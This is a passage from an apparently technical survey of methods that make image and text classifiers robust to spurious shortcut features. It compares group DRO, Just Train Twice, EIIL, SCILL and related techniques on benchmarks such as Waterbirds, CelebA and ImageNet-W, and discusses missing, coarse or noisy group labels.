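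Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified, is the clearest case of a method that reduces one weakness but worsens another. It almost eliminated the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds but increased the accuracy lost to misleading objects from 10.1 to 16.4 points.

A larger loss does not necessarily mean that the network relies more on the other shortcut. Alavi explains this with a model in which the evidence from each cue simply adds up. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the core feature and $s_j$ the strength of shortcut $j$. If the core feature points to the right label, the model classifies an image correctly when

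$$s_c + \sum_{j\ \text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

Suppose the car has strength 2, the background 2.5 and the second object 1.5. If only the background misleads, the total is $2+1.5-2.5=1$ and the answer is right. If training then removes the object's influence, the total falls to $2-2.5=-0.5$ and the answer is wrong, because the object no longer offsets the background. When both cues mislead, the same change raises the total from $-2$ to $-0.5$, so training improves the worst case but harms another group.

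Results for Just Train Twice fit this explanation. Swapping the second object changed 13.7% of its predictions, compared with 18.0% of ERM's, so by this measure it relied less on the object, even though its loss from misleading objects grew.

Alavi also tested the explanation on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Randomising the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds, 85.8% with randomised watermarks and 98.2% with both randomised.

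With more shortcuts, some groups are again likely to be empty. In another experiment, Alavi added four artificial cues to 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs, each cue matching the label 95% of the time. The expected number of training images in which all four cues mismatch the label is $8{,}000\times0.05^4=0.05$, so the training set almost certainly contains none. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%, compared with 0.0% for ERM. Randomising all four cues gave 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

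### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. They added a similar watermark to every validation image to create the ImageNet-W test set. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the original images to 49.4% on ImageNet-W, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

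Newer and larger models depended less on the watermark, but it still affected them. CLIP with a large vision transformer lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. Watermarked cartons also appear in LAION, a web-scale collection that others have used to train CLIP models, so more data does not automatically remove the shortcut.

It is unclear whether reducing texture bias makes this shortcut worse. With a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 52 points instead of 40, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is only six images. By other measures, the watermark affected this network less. Its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, and its average predicted probability of "carton" rose by 4.9 points instead of 7.6.

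Li and colleagues did not run group DRO on ImageNet because the dataset has no shortcut labels.

### No direct test of group DRO on shape and texture

No published experiment appears to train group DRO on shape–texture groups and test it on cue-conflict images, and the published results of *BiasBed* do not include group DRO. Any conclusion about texture therefore has to come from the tests with planted cues.

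Those tests suggest that group DRO could reduce reliance on texture if somebody first created and labelled images with conflicting textures. Few may be needed, because ten images per class in the rarest combination were enough for a large gain on UrbanCars. However, that network started from ImageNet features, and one that learns its features from scratch might need many more. COCO-on-Colours also shows that removing a strong shortcut can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

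Group DRO might then add little beyond the new images themselves, because ERM also has no reason to use texture if every class appears equally often with every texture. Group DRO would matter more with a few stylised images among many ordinary ones. But stylised images are harder to classify. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained and tested on stylised images had the correct class among its five best guesses for 79.0% of images, compared with 92.9% when it was trained and tested on ordinary ones. Without a baseline to account for this difference in difficulty, group DRO would probably shift most of its weight to the stylised images and lose accuracy on ordinary photographs, as happens when a network trains on Stylized ImageNet alone.

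## When group labels are missing, coarse or wrong

Group DRO and invariance penalties both rely on labels that somebody has to supply. These labels can fail in four ways:

- Nobody recorded any groups or environments.
- The labels leave out the attribute that matters, for example by recording the camera when the shortcut is the background.
- The groups are so coarse that one with a low average loss can contain a subset on which the model fails.
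- The groups are so small that their measured risk is mostly noise.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared several ways of grouping the training data for group DRO. Some groupings raised worst-group accuracy above the baseline and others lowered it below the baseline, so using badly chosen groups can be worse than using no groups.

When groups are small, a worst-case objective can pick out the wrong group even if every label is correct. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 20 groups, and each group has ten examples. There is a 77% chance that at least one group shows an error rate of 30% or more, and group DRO would then upweight a group that is no harder than the rest.

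### Coarse groups

Suppose the group labels on some photographs of cows record only whether each cow was outdoors or in a barn. Most outdoor cows stand on grass, but 50 stand on sand. The table gives invented errors for two models.

| Recorded group | Subset | Images | Errors, model C | Errors, model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | On grass | 950 | 19 (2%) | 57 (6%) |
| Outdoors | On sand | 50 | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) |
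| Outdoors | All | 1,000 | 49 (4.9%) | 62 (6.2%) |
| Barn | All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 80 (8%) |

With the recorded groups, both models have a worst-group error of 8%, so group DRO does not favour model D. Moving all the weight to the outdoor group would even favour model C. If cows on sand were a separate group, the worst-group error would be 60% for model C and 10% for model D.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) calls this problem hidden stratification. Its method trains a model with ERM, clusters the model's internal features, and uses the clusters as groups for group DRO. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing subclass without using subclass labels.

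Groups can also mix examples in a way that reweighting whole groups cannot undo. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a binary shortcut $S$ and a binary label $Y$.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with $Y=1$ when $S=0$ | 50% | 0% |
| Share with $Y=1$ when $S=1$ | 100% | 50% |

If both values of $S$ are equally common in each group, a mixture with weight $q$ on group 1 has shares of $q/2$ and $(1+q)/2$. The difference is always one half, so the shortcut predicts the label equally strongly in every mixture.

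Zhou and colleagues created a similar conflict in CelebA. One of their two groups held all 1,387 blond men and 48,749 dark-haired women, but no blond women. Raising this group's weight therefore makes the model less likely to use being male as a shortcut for dark hair, but more likely to use being female as one.

The proposed fix, group-conditional DRO, also reweights examples inside each group, giving extra weight to those with the highest losses. The larger the group, the smaller the share of its examples that get extra weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, always measured on the correct groups.

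| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, mixed groups | Group-conditional DRO, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Toxic tweets | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

With mixed groups, group DRO performs about as badly as ERM. The mixed groups for CelebA and MultiNLI were designed to be adversarial, but those for the tweets were four dialects of English, a division somebody might well use. Group-conditional DRO recovers much of the lost performance, although its average accuracy is six to eight points below group DRO's on CelebA and the tweets. Zhou and colleagues also chose all settings using correctly grouped validation data.

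Clustering does not always produce useful groups. When they clustered the tweets by meaning, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 32.8%, slightly below ERM's.

### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

If nobody has recorded the groups, the errors of an ordinary model may reveal them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this idea in four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM, but stop early so that it does not fit every training example.
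2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Copy each example in the error set a fixed number of times, and keep one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset with ERM.

The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method with that of ERM, group DRO and CVaR DRO, which repeatedly shifts weight to the examples with the highest current loss.

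| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO without using group labels for training. It matches group DRO on CivilComments, but so does simply balancing the labels, which makes that result less impressive.

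The error set matches the groups only roughly. On the Waterbirds dataset, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, whose background helps to classify them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting class imbalance.

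The exact images matter little, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group gave 86.0% accuracy. Keeping the set fixed matters more. Updating it every ten epochs lowered accuracy to 77.1%, which may explain why CVaR DRO does worse.

### Searching for the most revealing split

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model to divide the training data into two environments. Their method, EIIL, looks for the division that makes this model seem as unstable as possible:

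1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM, and then keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$.
3. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 gradient penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
4. Assign each example to an environment according to its probability.
5. Train a new model on these environments with IRM, group DRO or another method that needs environment labels.

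In the third step, the risk in each environment is a weighted average of the losses:

$$\tilde R_e(\tilde\Phi,q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i q_i(e)}$$

This is the reverse of IRM, which holds the environments fixed and changes the model to make the penalty small.

Creager and colleagues prove that, for a reference model that uses only colour on Colored MNIST, the most revealing split puts the digits whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. This is the split the search should find.

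| Rule | Correct in the original environments | Correct in the ideal inferred environments |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% and 90% | 100% and 0% |
| Shape | 75% and 75% | 75% and 75% |

Colour is much more clearly unstable across the inferred environments than across the original ones. The inferred environments should also help group DRO, which selects the colour rule when it uses the original ones, because they give the colour rule a worst-group error of 100% and the shape rule 25%.

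*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports results with both families of methods. The table gives test accuracy for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets. "Supplied labels" means the original environments for IRM and the true groups for group DRO.

| Dataset | Method for the final model | ERM | Inferred environments | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
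| Colored MNIST | IRM | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

On Colored MNIST, the inferred environments work at least as well as the original ones. On the other two datasets, group DRO gains more than half as much from the inferred environments as it does from true group labels.

For Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better results from a partly trained reference model, probably because networks learn the background early. For CivilComments, they used a faster approximation that separated the comments the reference model got right from those it got wrong. Just Train Twice makes the same division but uses it to set fixed weights.

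### Label noise and difficult examples

A model can misclassify an example because the label is wrong or the example is hard, even when no shortcut is involved. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 480 images would be mislabelled, while only 240 have a mismatched background. The examples the first model misclassifies could then be mostly mislabelled ones, and upweighting them would train the second model to reproduce the wrong labels.

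EIIL can mistake the core feature for the shortcut and the shortcut for the core feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. EIIL matched or beat IRM trained with the original environments when more than 20% of labels were flipped, but it failed when less than 10% were flipped, even though ERM did well in that range.

When few labels are flipped, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so EIIL's reference model learns shape. The split that best exposes this reliance on shape separates the digits with correct labels from those with flipped ones. Shape is then right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while colour is equally reliable in both, so an invariance penalty removes shape and keeps colour. EIIL worked at every noise level when given a reference model that used only colour. It therefore needs a reference model that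 has learned the shortcut, which is hard to confirm without knowing what the shortcut is.

Label noise also harms group DRO when attribute labels are known. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the labels were wrong. The paper notes that methods which infer groups and then run group DRO share this weakness.

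The fall may be so large partly because the groups differ so much in size. With 30% of labels flipped, about 1,049 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", alongside 39 real waterbirds on land. If the groups are based on the recorded labels, 96% of the group meant for waterbirds on land would be landbirds.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that avoids much of this damage by using a small, clean set with group labels to learn a weight for each training example. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong, because most mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero.

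### Tuning with the missing labels

Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the settings for all their methods. The table shows how worst-group test accuracy changes when the settings are chosen by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
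|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Just Train Twice tuned without group labels does worse on both datasets than ERM tuned with group labels. *Contextures* (2025) likewise calls it extremely hard to select a model without knowing its worst-group accuracy.

The validation set can be small, however. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labelling about a hundred images takes far less work than labelling a whole training set, but somebody still has to know which attribute to label.

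Some newer methods use no group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from a network that already fits its training data and applies a fixed perturbation to each input. Predictions flip far more often for examples that break the shortcut, because the network has fitted them individually instead of by a shared rule. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing with the true groups. The method also avoids the need to choose when to stop training the first model.

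A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, another method that doesn't use group labels. DISC uses a bank of candidate spurious attributes instead, so it still needs some outside knowledge of what the shortcut might be.

### When inferred groups are enough

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, derive two conditions that inferred groups must meet for an invariance penalty to remove every shortcut. They assume that core and spurious features are independent among examples with the same label.

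- **Falsity exposure:** any spurious feature that predicts the label, or any combination of such features, must relate to the label differently in different groups.
- **Label balance:** each label must make up the same share of every group.

A group with unbalanced labels can make a core feature look unstable. Suppose a digit's shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time for either label. In a group where half the labels are 1, a shape that indicates 1 is right 75% of the time, but in a group where 90% of the labels are 1, it is right 96% of the time. Shape would then fail the IRM condition, although the digits with each label look the same in both groups.

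The ideal inferred environments for Colored MNIST meet both conditions, but a second shortcut can break the first. Suppose colour matches the label for 90% of digits and a small patch matches it for 80%, independently of colour. A reference model follows colour when the two disagree, so splitting the data by its errors separates digits whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. The patch still matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, so an invariance penalty does not discourage a model from using it.

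The second condition can fail on real data. On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio between two labels was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other.

Their own method, SCILL, aims to meet both conditions:

1. Take a reference model that relies on the shortcuts.
2. Sort the training examples by its predictions, and split them into ranges until the predictions and labels are no longer clearly related within a range.
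3. Reweight the examples so that every range has the same mix of labels.
4. Train a new model with an invariance penalty, using the ranges as environments.

They prove that this removes the shortcuts if the reference model uses only spurious features and predicts the label as well as those features allow.

The table compares test accuracy on digits with two shortcuts, colour and a small patch, and on HANS, a language-inference test in which shared words no longer indicate entailment. EIIL and SCILL both use the IRMv1 penalty.

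| Test | Settings chosen on | ERM | EIIL | SCILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and patch | Ordinary validation data | 50.6 | 50.6 | 62.5 |
| Colour and patch | Data like the test set | 54.5 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| HANS | Ordinary validation data | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.1 |
| HANS | Data like the test set | 64.9 | 66.4 | 68.7 |

SCILL does better in every row, and its advantage on the digits is largest without access to test-like data. The best possible accuracy on the digits is about 75%. Giving SCILL the true shortcuts instead of a trained reference model raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 70.2%, and then unbalancing the labels lowered it to 59.4%. Both conditions therefore matter in practice, but checking falsity exposure requires knowing the spurious features.

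### Uncertain group labels

Another approach is to keep a worst-group objective but allow for doubt about the labels. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, point out that some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, so a single group label can be misleading. They train a classifier on a small group-labelled set to estimate the probability $p_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and then minimise

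$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i p_{ig}$$

An image with a 70% chance of having a land background counts mostly towards the land group and partly towards the water group. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method is the same as group DRO with the usual adjustment for group size.

The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for group DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs. The larger benefit is that the method needs group labels only for the validation set. With 5% of those labels, it still reached 89.2% and 89.4%.

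*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) uses a known limit on the rate of labelling errors. If at most 10% of a group's members have the wrong group label, the probability of any event differs by at most ten percentage points between the true group and the recorded one. The method takes the worst case over all distributions within that distance of each recorded group. This gives a guarantee for the true groups, but requires a reliable limit on the error rate.

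### Shift inside a group

Correct group labels do not help if the distribution within a group changes at test time. Jo and colleagues allow for this with hierarchical ambiguity sets, which let each group's distribution shift, and let it shift further for smaller groups. In Waterbirds, the allowed distance is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

Jo and colleagues' algorithm adds one step to group DRO. Before updating the group weights and the model, it shifts each example's internal features by up to the allowed distance in a direction that raises the loss. The model therefore trains on slightly harder versions of the examples, especially in small groups. Jo and colleagues prove that this minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk over the larger set.

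To test it, they changed the smallest group in three datasets between training and test. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Change inside the smallest group | Group DRO | Hierarchical sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | None | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Colored MNIST | Digits rotated by 90° at test | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | None | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds at test | 91.7 | 93.7 |
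| CelebA | None | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA | Glasses only at test | 59.8 | 72.1 |

Group DRO and hierarchical sets perform almost equally well when the data within each group don't change between training and test. Hierarchical sets give the clearest gain on CelebA, where group DRO loses almost 30 points because the blond men wear glasses in the test set but not in training. They recover 12 of those points. The gain on rotated digits is less certain because group DRO's accuracy varied by about eight points between runs.

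Oddly, group DRO and the method from Jo and colleagues both do better on Waterbirds with the change inside the group than without it. Jo and colleagues trace this to three landbird species that are mislabelled as waterbirds in the original dataset. With corrected labels and no change inside the group, group DRO reached 94.1% and their method 95.1%.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) combine the same two kinds of uncertainty but shift the inputs instead of the internal features. They predicted income from census data, grouped people by race and income, and changed the mix of education levels between training and test. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for their method. The five-point lead over group DRO is about as large as the variation between runs.

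The method's lead over group DRO grew in tests on several other mixes of education levels. Its worst-group accuracy was 60–63%, compared with about 40–45% for group DRO, though the 60–63% range comes from the method's best-performing robustness setting.
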